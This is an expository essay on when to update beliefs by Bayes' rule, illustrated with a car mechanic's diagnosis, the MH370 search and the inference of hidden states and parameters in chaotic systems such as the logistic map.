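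The decision to continue searching also depends on who pays. Malaysia has agreed to give Ocean Infinity $70 million if it finds the wreck and nothing if it doesn't. If searching the rest of the site would cost the company $10 million (an invented figure), it would need at least a one in seven chance of success to break even on average. Malaysia's decision hardly depends on the probability, because it pays only if the search succeeds. Voice 370, a group that represents some of the families, has used this argument to urge the government to grant any extension the company requests.

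In June 2026 Malaysia extended the contract by a year. The search resumed on 6 December, and Xinhua's *Malaysia confirms resumption of search for MH370 wreckage* (2026) reports that the vessel will work for a total of 60 days, with about 7,429 square kilometres left to cover. The ATSB has said that nobody can establish for certain why the aircraft was lost until someone finds it.

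## Whether to update fully: the arguments and the objections

Full updating means using Bayes' rule and all the evidence to revise the probability of every possible cause, then taking all of those probabilities into account when deciding what to do. A simpler policy is to find the most likely cause and act as if it were certain.

Suppose a car engine keeps stalling. A mechanic is sure that exactly one part is to blame, and gives the fuel pump a probability of 0.40, the ignition coil 0.35 and a sensor 0.25. A new pump fixes only the first fault. A new ignition unit, which costs the same and includes a coil and sensor, fixes either of the other two. Acting on the most likely cause means replacing the pump, which has a 40 per cent chance of working, when replacing the ignition unit has a 60 per cent chance.

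Here the choice depends on how probable the other causes are, which a single best guess leaves out. Treating the most likely cause first would be right if each fault needed its own remedy and all the remedies cost the same.

This is a good reason to use all the probabilities, but it doesn't show how to revise them. Bayes' rule is a theorem about the probabilities a person holds at one time. Suppose the probability that a pump is faulty is 0.4, and a pressure test always reads low if it is faulty and one time in six otherwise. The probability of a low reading is 0.4 + 0.6/6, or 0.5, and the probability of a faulty pump given a low reading is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A second mechanic could agree with all of these figures, see a low reading, and move only to 0.6 without violating the theorem. Adopting 0.8 as the new probability after seeing the reading is called conditionalization, and philosophers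 have several arguments that rationality requires it.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

The best-known argument involves a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person will accept but that together guarantee a loss. According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016), Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone whose probabilities break the rules of probability theory is vulnerable to one. The philosopher David Lewis extended the proof to how people revise their beliefs, and Paul Teller published Lewis's proof in 1973.

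The argument assumes that someone who gives an event a probability of p will buy or sell, at a price of p, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A bookmaker who knows that the second mechanic plans to move to 0.6 can then arrange three bets:

1. Before the test, the mechanic pays 0.40 for a ticket that pays 1 if the reading is low and the pump is faulty.
2. Also before the test, the mechanic pays 0.30 for a ticket that pays 0.60 if the reading is normal.
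3. If the reading is low, the mechanic sells, for 0.60, a ticket that pays 1 if the pump is faulty.

The mechanic considers each price fair at the time of the bet, but loses 0.10 in every case.

| Outcome | First bet | Second bet | Third bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reading | −0.40 | +0.30 | none | −0.10 |
| Low reading, pump faulty | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.10 |
| Low reading, pump sound | −0.40 | −0.30 | +0.60 | −0.10 |

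If the mechanic planned to move to 0.9, the bookmaker could take the other side of similar bets. A mechanic who plans to move to 0.8 is safe from a guaranteed loss. Every bet then has an average gain of zero under the original probabilities, and a set of bets with an average gain of zero cannot lose money in every case.

Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a similar example with a certain loss of two cents, and notes that the third bet has to come later than the other two. Critics object that the mechanic may simply have changed their mind before the third bet. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, compare this to someone who buys cinema tickets in the morning and sells them at a small loss in the afternoon. That person would have more money if they had done neither, but changing one's mind is not irrational.

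The bookmaker also has to know the plan before the test. A mechanic with no settled plan might move to 0.6 or to 0.9, so the bookmaker wouldn't know which side of the bets to take. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen concluded that the argument applies only to people who commit to a rule in advance. It therefore shows only that planning to move to 0.6 conflicts with the mechanic's present probabilities, not that someone who ends up at 0.6 without planning to has made a mistake.

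### Aiming at accuracy

Someone who never bets may still want accurate beliefs. Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue that anyone who wants accurate beliefs should plan to conditionalize. They assume that the person has a list of possible findings, exactly one of which will turn out true, and that the person should choose the plan with the lowest expected inaccuracy.

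One measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, the square of the gap between a probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Given a low reading, the mechanics' own figures imply an 80 per cent chance that the pump is faulty. The expected inaccuracy of moving to 0.8 is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

and that of moving to 0.6 is

0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20

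Treating the pump as certainly faulty, as the best-guess policy does, also gives 0.20.

The result depends on how inaccuracy is measured. If inaccuracy were the gap itself instead of its square, moving to 0.8 would have an expected inaccuracy of 0.32, and jumping to certainty would have only 0.20. Greaves and Wallace need a strictly proper measure, one by which anyone with coherent probabilities expects those probabilities to score better than any others. This requirement is reasonable, since a measure without this property would reward people for reporting more confidence than they have. But a critic could say that it assumes part of the conclusion.

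The argument also concerns plans, and once the reading is in, it isn't obvious why the old, out-of-date probabilities should still decide what to believe. *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023) takes up an argument by Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew that starts after the evidence has arrived. Their argument keeps the prior weights but drops the possibilities that the evidence has ruled out. After a low reading, a faulty pump has a weight of 0.4 and a sound one 0.1, and the probability x of a fault that minimises 0.4 × (1 − x)² + 0.1 × x² is again 0.8. Someone who denies that the old probabilities should still decide what to believe can still object to using these weights.

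Pettigrew and Briggs wanted an argument that doesn't rely on expected values, because some decision theorists think a rational person can give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes. They add the inaccuracy of a person's present probabilities to the inaccuracy of their updating plan. They prove that for every combination of probabilities and plan that breaks the rule, there is one that follows it and is more accurate however the world turns out.

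The second mechanic gives a probability of 0.5 to a low reading and 0.4 to a low reading with a faulty pump, and plans to give 0.6 to a faulty pump if the reading is low. Someone else gives 0.535 to a low reading and 0.348 to a low reading with a faulty pump, and plans to move to 0.65, which is 0.348/0.535 rounded. Scoring just these three numbers for each person gives the following totals.

| Outcome | Second mechanic | Alternative |
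|---|---|---|
| Normal reading | 0.410 | 0.407 |
| Low reading, pump faulty | 0.770 | 0.764 |
| Low reading, pump sound | 0.770 | 0.760 |

The alternative does slightly better in every row. It changes both the prior and the plan, yet still moves only to 0.65. Dominance therefore requires the prior and the plan to fit each other, but doesn't determine which to change.

Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, found a mistake in the theorem. Pettigrew and Briggs had claimed that no combination that follows the rule could be beaten in this way. But Bayes' rule is undefined for evidence with a prior probability of zero, because applying it would mean dividing by zero. Someone could therefore plan to respond to such evidence by becoming certain of a falsehood, and still count as following the rule. A more sensible plan would be more accurate if the evidence arrived, and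 equally accurate otherwise. Nielsen proved corrected theorems that restore the argument.

Both accuracy arguments assume that accuracy is the only thing that makes beliefs good. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024) doubt this in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*. Pettigrew and Briggs themselves admit that a sceptic could care about accuracy at each moment but not across a lifetime, and they aren't sure how to settle that dispute.

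### Free evidence and better choices

People also want evidence because it helps them choose. By Good's theorem of 1967, free evidence never lowers expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

Without the pressure test, the best choice is the ignition unit, which works 60 per cent of the time. With a free test, the first mechanic replaces the pump after a low reading, which works 80 per cent of the time, and the ignition unit after a normal one, which always works. The overall success rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1, or 90 per cent. The general proof compares two quantities:

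average over findings of the best option's value given each finding ≥ value of the best single option

The left side can't be smaller, because one way to respond to the findings is to ignore them and choose the same option every time.

The theorem assumes that the person updates by Bayes' rule, and free evidence can harm someone who doesn't. Suppose the engine whines 50 per cent of the time if the pump is faulty and 40 per cent of the time if it isn't. A whine raises the probability that the pump is faulty from 0.40 to 0.45, so replacing the ignition unit is still the better choice. A mechanic who overreacts and replaces the pump whenever the engine whines would fix it only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one who ignores the sound and always replaces the ignition unit.

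Pettigrew and Briggs describe a more general argument that Peter M. Brown made in 1976. For any updating plan other than conditionalization, there is some set of options for which a person should expect to do worse by following that plan. An error in a probability does harm only when it changes the decision. If the only choice is between the pump and the ignition unit, moving to 0.6 after a low reading does no harm, because the pump still looks like the better choice. But suppose that a new pump costs 70 and saves 100 if the old one was faulty. At 0.8 the mechanic replaces the pump, for an average gain of 10, but at 0.6 the mechanic leaves it alone.

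Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion clearly false as it stands and examines the assumptions behind the proof. One is that looking at something doesn't change it. But opening an oven to check on a soufflé can make it collapse, so gathering evidence can do harm even when it costs no money. This restricts the theorem without undermining it, since a cook can take the risk of collapse into account when deciding whether to look.

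### Cox's derivation

The physicist Richard Cox argued in 1946 that any sensible way of measuring plausibility with numbers must be equivalent to probability theory. His two main assumptions were that the plausibility of a statement determines the plausibility of its denial, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. With some further conditions, these assumptions imply that the numbers are probabilities on a different scale. Bayes' rule then follows because "A and B" means the same as "B and A".

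The two main assumptions don't lead to probability theory without the further conditions. For example, a rule that gives "A and B" the smaller of the numbers assigned to A and to B satisfies both assumptions but isn't probability theory. Cox excluded this rule by requiring the method of combining numbers to be mathematically smooth.

*A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (Halpern, 2011; early version 1996) proves that smoothness isn't enough. The counterexample has 12 possibilities, and their plausibilities almost all match a probability distribution. In probability theory, 3/5 of 5/19 and 3/11 of 11/19 both equal 3/19. In Halpern's system, the first is slightly less than 3/19 and the second is exactly 3/19, and no change of scale can remove the difference. Cox's proof requires that combining three numbers gives the same result whichever two we combine first. His reasoning establishes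 this only for numbers that occur together in some chain of events, and with 12 possibilities there are too few of these.

In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern considers several repairs to the theorem. One is to add irrelevant events, such as coin tosses, until the plausibilities come as close as we like to every number on the scale. Halpern finds this unnatural because it requires beliefs about events that nobody wanted to consider. But the requirement seems modest, since a mechanic who can judge how plausible an engine fault is can also judge the plausibility of that fault together with a given result of ten coin tosses. It is a bigger assumption that plausibility is a single number. As Halpern points out, this means that of any two events, one must be at least as plausible as the other.

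According to *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015), no proof then available covered both a pair of dice and the infinite spaces of functions that some Bayesian statisticians use. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) covers the dice. It derives probability theory from four requirements about preserving features of ordinary logic, without assuming that plausibility values are densely packed or that any two can be compared. The result applies only to finite problems and finite approximations of infinite ones.

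These proofs concern how plausible a statement is given certain information. To show that people should change their beliefs, they also need the premise that a person's belief in a statement should match its plausibility given everything that person now knows. That premise is easier to accept than most of the premises in the other arguments.

### Knowing what the evidence could have been

The pressure test was unusual as evidence because exactly one of "low" and "normal" would be true, and the mechanic was certain to learn which. The accuracy arguments assume that all evidence is like this. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, gives the example of someone about to turn on a radio, who may learn that it is raining in Singapore. If the radio produces only static, it could be raining there without the listener finding out.

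Suppose the listener gives rain in Singapore a probability of 0.5, and the radio would report rain there 60 per cent of the time if it were raining and never otherwise. The listener hears no report. Someone who updates only on what they have learned about the weather, which is nothing, stays at 0.5. But silence is more likely if it is dry, so applying Bayes' rule to the silence lowers the probability of rain to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29.

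Schoenfield proves that, in general, the most accurate plan is to conditionalize on the fact that one learned something, not merely on the thing learned. In the standard Monty Hall game, after the player picks door 1, conditionalizing on there being a goat behind door 3 gives door 2 a probability of 1/2, while conditionalizing on the host having revealed that goat gives the correct 2/3. This improves the expected Brier score for door 2 from 0.25 to 0.22.

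This is a good repair, but it requires a lot of self-knowledge, because anyone who learns something must be certain of having learned exactly that. Schoenfield points out that a listener might take in a report without noticing the announcer's accent, and that small children learn about the world before they can think about their own experiences. The requirement is easy to meet for a laboratory result but much harder for a vague impression of a witness's honesty.

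### Favouring the best explanation

People often settle on whichever hypothesis would best explain what they have seen, which philosophers call inference to the best explanation. Acting on the most likely cause is a crude version. In a subtler version, people keep a probability for every hypothesis but raise that of the best explanation above what Bayes' rule allows. The philosopher Igor Douven has defended such rules for updating.

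*Accuracy and explanation* (2020), a blog post about Douven's work, gives an example with eleven coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. Somebody picks a coin, tosses it ten times and gets five tails. If each coin was equally likely to be picked, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.27 to the fair coin and 0.22 to each of the coins with a 40 or 60 per cent chance of heads. If the fair coin gets a bonus of 0.1 for explaining the result best, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1, the fair coin's probability rises to 0.34.

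Van Fraassen objected in 1989 that a bookmaker could exploit anyone who followed a rule of this kind, as with the second mechanic. The bonus also makes beliefs slightly less accurate on average, raising the expected sum of squared errors for all eleven coins from 0.802 to 0.807. A defender of the bonus can cite the case where the coin is fair, in which it lowers the total from 0.66 to 0.54, but it raises the total from 0.76 to 0.82 if the true chance of heads is 40 per cent.

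The bonus would help on average if fair coins were common enough, but how common they are belongs in the prior. The best reply on behalf of full updating is that a hypothesis that explains the evidence well usually makes it probable, which the likelihood already reflects. If simple or unifying hypotheses deserve extra credit, that can go in the prior too. Explanation can then guide the choice of priors and likelihoods without conflicting with Bayes' rule.

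Legal scholars have a similar dispute about whether courts should compare the two sides' explanations or calculate probabilities. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) argues that the two views are compatible, because proof aims to compare explanations and probability theory shows how to do so consistently. The paper uses Cox's theorem to turn relative plausibility into posterior odds, so it relies on the assumptions that Halpern questioned. Even without the theorem, an explanation can be better than its rival and still be improbable. If the prosecution's story has a probability of 0.4, the defence's 0.2 and all other stories a combined 0.4, the odds favour the prosecution's story over the defence's by 2 to 1, but it is probably false.

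### Small worlds

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave one of the most influential arguments for expected utility, showing that a person whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with some set of probabilities. But he thought the theory applied only to "small worlds", in which someone can list every relevant state of the world and work out the consequence of every action in each. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, looking before you leap would mean planning your whole life in advance for every contingency, and Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic that way.

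The mechanic's problem is a small world, and describing it in more detail can reverse the decision. Suppose the 0.25 for "the sensor" consists of 0.04 for the sensor itself and 0.21 for the wiring leading to it. The ignition unit comes with a new sensor but no new wiring, so replacing the unit works only 39 per cent of the time, and the pump is the better choice after all. The mechanic calculated correctly but treated two faults with different remedies as one.

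This problem differs from a missing hypothesis because the original list did cover the faulty wiring. Savage wanted the answer in a small world to agree with the answer in a larger, more detailed one, but usually nobody has the larger one to compare it with. The best reply is that every method of deciding simplifies the world, and writing down states and consequences at least makes the simplification visible. A mechanic can split the causes that matter most to the decision and see whether the choice changes, but the theory has no rule for when to stop splitting.

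### Declining to give one number

None of these arguments determines the priors. If two people start with priors of 0.5 and 0.01 and both update perfectly on a finding with a likelihood ratio of 9, they end up at 0.90 and 0.08. With so little evidence, the answer still depends mostly on the prior. After three independent findings of that strength, they would be at 0.999 and 0.88. Shared evidence can therefore bring people closer together if they agree about the likelihoods and neither started at zero.

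Treating all possibilities as equally probable doesn't always give a single answer. In an example of van Fraassen's, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and we know nothing else about them. If every length is equally probable, a cube has a 1/2 chance of having sides shorter than half a metre. But if every face area is equally probable, the chance is 1/4, and if every volume is equally probable, it is 1/8.

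In *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025), the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argued that in such cases it can be rational not to have a single probability. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, makes the idea easier to accept by imagining a friend who says the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.50496847. Hardly anybody thinks all eight digits mean something. DiGiovanni's claim is stronger than a warning about rounding, because it allows someone to judge that two events are not equally probable and that neither is more probable than the other.

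On this view, a set of probability distributions represents what a person believes. Suppose a third mechanic, who has never seen this kind of car, can say only that the probability that the pump is at fault is between 0.35 and 0.65. Repairing the ignition unit is the better choice if the probability is below 0.5, and repairing the pump is better if it is above. DiGiovanni starts from a rule called maximality, under which a person prefers one option to another only if it has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. The rule permits either repair, and a small discount on one of them wouldn't settle the matter, whereas a mechanic who thought the two repairs exactly equal would choose the cheaper one even if the difference were a penny.

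Most of the arguments for conditionalization do not rule out this position. The third mechanic can update every distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and decline any bet that looks unfavourable under some of them. DiGiovanni holds that people with such beliefs can avoid guaranteed losses. The betting argument, by contrast, assumes that for every event there is one price at which a person would both buy and sell a bet on it. Cox made a similar assumption by representing each degree of belief as a single number.

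Good's theorem is harder to keep. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that it doesn't extend to imprecise probabilities under plausible decision rules. For example, suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the third mechanic can take a bet that wins 3 on heads and loses 2 on tails. The bet is clearly good, since it is worth 0.5 on average. A friend who has seen the coin and knows what is wrong with the engine offers to say whether the statements "the coin landed heads" and "the pump is faulty" have the same truth value. If they do, the probability of heads becomes the probability of a faulty pump, which is anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. If they don't, it becomes the probability of a sound pump, which has the same range. Either way, the bet is now worth somewhere between −0.25 and 1.25 on average. The mechanic no longer has a clear reason to take it, and so might reasonably have declined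 the friend's offer.

Another objection is that an interval replaces one arbitrary number with two. DiGiovanni accepts that the endpoints are arbitrary but thinks an interval is still less arbitrary than a single figure. Critics also point out that skilled forecasters give precise probabilities for murky political questions and do better than chance, which suggests that their exact figures contain information. DiGiovanni replies that someone who gives an interval isn't guessing at random, and that success with political events may not carry over to much stranger questions, such as how our actions affect the far future. Giving out malaria bed nets, for example, could affect population growth, and through it many other things, for centuries. Under maximality, someone who cares about all of these effects equally may be unable to say whether the bed nets do more good than granting wishes to sick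 children. Some philosophers think this conclusion is absurd enough to refute the view.

For an engine fault or an illness, past cases usually keep the range of reasonable prior probabilities narrow, and it is easy to check whether the decision changes within that range. If it stays the same, choosing a single prior over the whole range makes no practical difference. If the decision changes, a single prior still gives a definite recommendation, but that recommendation may depend on a digit chosen without good reason.

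### An ideal for limited reasoners

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, holds that any reasoning that works does so because it approximates Bayesian reasoning. Nobody can calculate the ideal answer to most questions, but he argues that Bayesian probability theory will explain both the successes and the failures of whatever approximation people use.

Richard Ngo quotes this claim and argues against it in *Against strong bayesianism*. He objects only to treating Bayesian theory as the ideal for all reasoning, not to Bayesian statistics. He compares the ideal Bayesian to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that looks up every response in a gigantic table. Blockhead could behave perfectly without thinking, so studying it would teach us little about how to think. An ideal Bayesian would have to consider every way the universe could be and work out what each predicts,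 which is also nothing like human reasoning.

Ngo then imagines someone trying to become more like an ideal Bayesian. Because the ideal Bayesian has already absorbed all past evidence, this person asks whether to ignore old observations. They also ask whether to think up as many far-fetched hypotheses as possible, or calculate probabilities to as many digits as they can. A Bayesian friend says no each time, appealing to common sense. Ngo concludes that the friend's advice rests mostly on intuition, and that useful habits such as starting from base rates would be better justified if each had to be defended on its own merits.

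The best reply is a reader's comment on the essay that compares Bayesian reasoning to the Carnot engine, a theoretical heat engine of maximum efficiency. Nobody can improve a car by writing the Carnot engine's equations on the casing, but engineers who understand it know what limits a real engine and where it wastes energy. Another reader describes working on a company's spelling checker, whose code combined a prior with evidence, although nobody there remembered this. Two numbers in the formula differed for no reason the reader could find in the theory. Investigating the difference revealed that the company had been testing the program partly on its training data. Correcting this improved the program considerably.

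The ideal can therefore help people find mistakes, but moving closer to it in one respect can make the answer worse. In the example of the two colleagues who accuse a clerk of stealing a parcel, the correct likelihood ratio is 9 if the second merely repeats the first. A manager who is too sceptical gives each statement a ratio of only 3 but wrongly treats the two as independent, which gives 3 × 3, or 9. If a course in probability corrected only the manager's scepticism, the ratio would become 9 × 9, or 81, and the manager's estimate of the probability that the clerk is guilty would rise from 0.08 to 0.45. Bayes' rule explains why the manager's original answer was right, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the explanation helps only someone who has noticed both errors.

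## When tiny differences decide the outcome

Investigators know what to look for when a boiler leaks or an aircraft crashes because these events leave traces, but some causes leave no trace, such as the slight disturbance of the air that decides where a storm breaks.

A one-line formula is enough to show the difficulty:

next x = 4x(1 − x)

Mathematicians call this formula the logistic map. It can serve as a crude model of an animal population, where each step is one generation and x is the population's size as a fraction of the most its habitat can hold. The formula has no random element, and if x starts between 0 and 1, it stays there.

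### Forwards and backwards

Berliner (1992), in *Statistics, Probability and Chaos*, compared a series that starts at 0.31 with one that starts at 0.310001.

| Step | Starting at 0.31 | Starting at 0.310001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0022 | 0.0022 |
| 10 | 0.9929 | 0.9931 |
| 15 | 0.178 | 0.206 |
| 18 | 0.112 | 0.342 |
| 19 | 0.398 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.958 | 0.360 |

The two series stay close for the first ten steps, but by step 20 they are unrelated. The gap between them doubles at each step on average, and a millionth doubled 20 times is slightly more than 1, the width of the whole range.

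Working backwards is also hard. A value of 0.36 can come from either 0.1 or 0.9. Two steps back there are four possible values (0.026, 0.342, 0.658 and 0.974), and 20 steps back there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. If our prior for the starting value matches how often values in a long series fall in each part of the range, all of these possible starting values have the same posterior probability. Exactly half are above 0.5, so even knowing the present value exactly doesn't tell us which half of the range the series started in.

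Du and Smith (2014) point out in *Rising Above Chaotic Likelihoods* that this merging of different pasts is a separate problem from chaos. Many chaotic systems with two or more variables are one-to-one, so each present state has exactly one past. But an investigator would need to know the present state extremely precisely to recover that past. Berliner's example is the Hénon map, which shrinks areas as it runs forwards. Running it backwards stretches them, so a small error about the present again becomes a large one.

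### Likelihoods with a million peaks

Investigators seldom have a perfect measurement, but they may have a series of rough ones. Suppose each reading of x has a typical error of 0.1, and the reading at step 20 is 0.96. Starting from 0.31, x should be 0.958 at that step, while starting from 0.310001, it should be 0.360. If the errors are normally distributed, this single reading favours 0.31 over 0.310001 by about 66 million to 1.

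Even with evidence that strong, the starting value is hard to find, because 1,048,576 starting values predict a reading of exactly 0.96. The likelihood has a peak at each of them, with about half a million deep troughs in between. Someone who tries a starting value that fits badly learns almost nothing about the values near it. Berliner (1991), in *Likelihood and Bayesian Prediction of Chaotic Systems*, drew attention to such "chaotic likelihoods", which can make a Bayesian analysis fail even when the equations are known perfectly.

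Du and Smith give an example with 32 readings, again with a typical error of 0.1. They tried 1,024 starting values spread across the range. The best made the readings about 10⁵⁷ times less probable than the true starting value did. Another 1,024 values, all within 0.01 of the true one, didn't fit well either. The likelihood is a smooth curve only within about a ten-millionth of the true value, so a search has no slope to follow until it gets that close.

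The usual practice of comparing candidates with each other would hide this failure. One of the 1,024 values must fit better than the rest, and after rescaling it could have a posterior close to 1. Du and Smith call the situation "equidismality", meaning that every candidate is dismal. As with the fair coin and two wrong hypotheses, the remedy is to check the fit against a fixed standard. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the log likelihood of the true starting value, leaving out constants, is

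−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²

For 32 readings, this score averages −16, with a standard deviation of 4. If the best candidate scores −150, the search has failed, even if that candidate is far ahead of the others.

### What endless readings leave open

More data would not solve the problem, at least for the present state of a system. Judd and Smith (2001) proved this in *Indistinguishable states I. Perfect model scenario*. Even an observer with a perfect model and noisy readings going back forever cannot single out the true present state, because some other states have pasts too similar to its own.

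Consider two states that are a distance d apart now. In a system where gaps double at each step, they were d/2 apart one step ago, d/4 apart two steps ago, and so on. Judd and Smith calculate how likely the readings are to leave the two indistinguishable. With normally distributed errors, the probability is

exp(−(sum of squared gaps) / 4σ²)

If the present gap equals the typical error σ, the latest reading alone gives a probability of exp(−1/4), or 0.78. The squared gaps over the infinite past add up to 4σ²/3, so the full record lowers the probability only to exp(−1/3), or 0.72. The old readings add little because the two states were then almost in the same place. If the gap had always been σ, each reading would have multiplied the probability by 0.78, and enough readings would have made it possible to distinguish the states.

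Judd and Smith also calculated these sets of indistinguishable states for the Ikeda map, a chaotic system from laser physics. The sets were thin curves through the region where the system moves, and many folded back on themselves. In such a case the average of all the plausible states may be one the system never visits, so a single best estimate with an error bar is misleading.

Data can reveal an earlier state more precisely than the present one, because small differences at the start grow larger in later readings. If gaps double at each step, an error of 0.1 in the reading at step 31 corresponds to an error of only about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ in the starting value. The data therefore contain the information about the start, if anyone can find a way to extract it.

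### Searching through whole histories

Du and Smith found a method that treats the 32 readings as a rough draft of the whole history, instead of guessing a starting value and running the formula forwards. The draft breaks the formula at every step, because no reading x is followed by exactly 4x(1 − x). They add up the squares of these mismatches and adjust all 32 values together, a little at a time, in the direction that reduces the total fastest. The search can't get stuck at a false low point, because every minimum of the total is a history that obeys the formula exactly.

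In practice they stop after 1,024 rounds of adjustment. They then take the first value of the adjusted history as a candidate and work backwards from the later values to get more candidates. At each backward step they discard any value more than three standard deviations from the reading for that time, which usually leaves only one of the two possible values.

Du and Smith tested the method on 2,048 sets of noisy readings from the same starting value. In every case it found candidates with a likelihood at least 37 per cent of the true value's, and often higher than the true value's. The nearest good candidate was typically about 10⁻¹¹ from the true value with 32 readings, 5 × 10⁻⁷ with 16, and 0.0003 with 8. This is an impressive answer to Berliner's challenge, although it depends on having the correct equation and a reading at every step. Du and Smith think the method could help meteorologists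 reconstruct past weather.

The method does not extend easily to unknown parameters, such as the 4 in the logistic map. For any given parameter value, the possible histories are well defined and the search can move towards them. Nobody has found a similar way to direct a search through the possible parameter values. Du and Smith conclude that this half of Berliner's challenge remains unsolved.

### Forecasts as clouds of states

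The standard remedy in forecasting is to run the model forwards from many states that fit the data and count how many lead to rain, instead of trying to find the one true state. This is called an ensemble forecast. When Du and Smith wrote, weather services typically ran about 51 starting states through models with around ten million variables, usually every six hours.

An ensemble gives well-calibrated probabilities if the model is right and the starting states represent what the forecaster knows, but these probabilities become less informative the further ahead the forecast goes. Berliner explains that, under mild conditions, any smooth distribution over starting values eventually turns into the system's long-run distribution. For the logistic map, that long-run distribution gives a 20 per cent probability to values above 0.9 and 6 per cent to values between 0.45 and 0.55. A forecast for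 step 100 cannot usefully add to these figures, even if the starting value is known to six decimal places and everyone agrees on the prior.

### Comparing patterns in place of paths

An ecologist may want to know what kind of process makes a population rise and fall, rather than which disturbance caused it to peak in a particular week. Wood (2010), in *Statistical inference for noisy nonlinear ecological dynamic systems*, proposed a method for such questions that ignores the population's exact path.

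The first step is to reduce the data to summary statistics that don't depend on exact timing, such as the average population or the number of peaks. For each setting of the model's parameters, a computer then simulates many series and records the mean and spread of the same statistics. Treating the statistics as normally distributed gives what Wood calls a synthetic likelihood, which can be used in Bayes' rule like any other likelihood.

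Suppose a record of caged flies contains 12 population peaks. Simulations average 11 peaks with one setting for how quickly the flies reproduce and 18 with another, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is exp((6² − 1²)/8), or about 79 to 1 in favour of the first setting, even if no simulation has a peak on the right day. Wood used the method to find out what drove the fluctuations in the ecologist A. J. Nicholson's classic blowfly experiments.

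The approach has two drawbacks. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) explains that each evaluation of the likelihood requires a new batch of simulated datasets. The summaries may also discard the information that matters. If both settings produced 12 peaks on average, the count would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if the peaks had quite different shapes. *Beyond Bayesian Inference* (2025) describes a way to keep more of the information by comparing the overall shape of the region a chaotic system moves through.

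Shamekh and Acquaviva (2026), in *Linking Dynamical Time Scales and Experimental Design to Parameter Identifiability*, used a neural network to choose the summaries. One of their test cases was a simplified model of the atmosphere with eight slow variables, each connected to eight fast ones. They trained the network on 35,900 simulated series, made with 718 settings of four parameters, to turn a series directly into a probability distribution over the parameters. For several parameters, the network did about as well with a short record as standard statistics did with a much longer one.

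The parameters that govern the fast variables were hard to estimate from the slow variables, even when the record was 50 times longer. Adding averages of the fast variables helped even with the shortest record. As with the puddle and the pressure gauge, a different kind of evidence helped more than a larger amount of the same kind.

Other researchers look for a single best estimate. *Comparing Deterministic and Stochastic Parameter Recovery Algorithms Applied to Chaotic Systems* (2026) found that methods without random sampling were fast, and recovered parameters more accurately than sampling methods when the readings had little noise. But a single estimate can obscure how uncertain the parameters are. In *A Data-Assimilation-Augmented Optimization Framework for Parameter Estimation in Dynamical Systems* (2026), a new optimization method gave accurate estimates from readings of one variable,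 but a Bayesian analysis suggested that several parameter values might fit the same readings, especially when the readings were noisy.

### When the equations are slightly wrong

So far the investigator has had the right equations, with only some of the numbers in them unknown. With structural model error, the equations themselves are wrong. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that this is a worse problem than chaos.

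The story begins with Laplace's idea of an intelligence that knows every law of nature and the exact state of everything, and so can calculate the whole future. In the story, this "demon" has two apprentices. The Senior Apprentice knows the true equations but has only noisy observations. The Freshman also has noisy observations, and his equations are slightly wrong.

The demon asks both to forecast the fish population of a pond, week by week. The Freshman uses the logistic map. The true rule is

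next x = 0.9 × 4x(1 − x) + 0.1 × (16/5) × x(1 − 2x² + x³)

After one step, the results of the two rules never differ by more than 0.005, though the rules look quite different. At x = 0.853, for example, one gives 0.500 and the other 0.495.

Both apprentices start with the same cloud of 1,024 states and run it forwards. Their forecasts overlap fairly well after two and four weeks. After eight weeks they hardly overlap, and the true population is where the Senior predicted, while the Freshman is confident of things that don't happen. Frigg and colleagues repeated the test with 2,048 different starting clouds. After eight weeks, the Freshman's probabilities agreed with the Senior's in only about a quarter of cases, and in almost half they were as badly wrong as in the first example.

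The timing is to be expected, since an error of 0.005 that doubles every week fills the whole range in about eight weeks. Uncertainty about the starting state grows just as fast, but an ensemble represents it by spreading out. The Freshman's error moves the whole ensemble to the wrong place without widening it.

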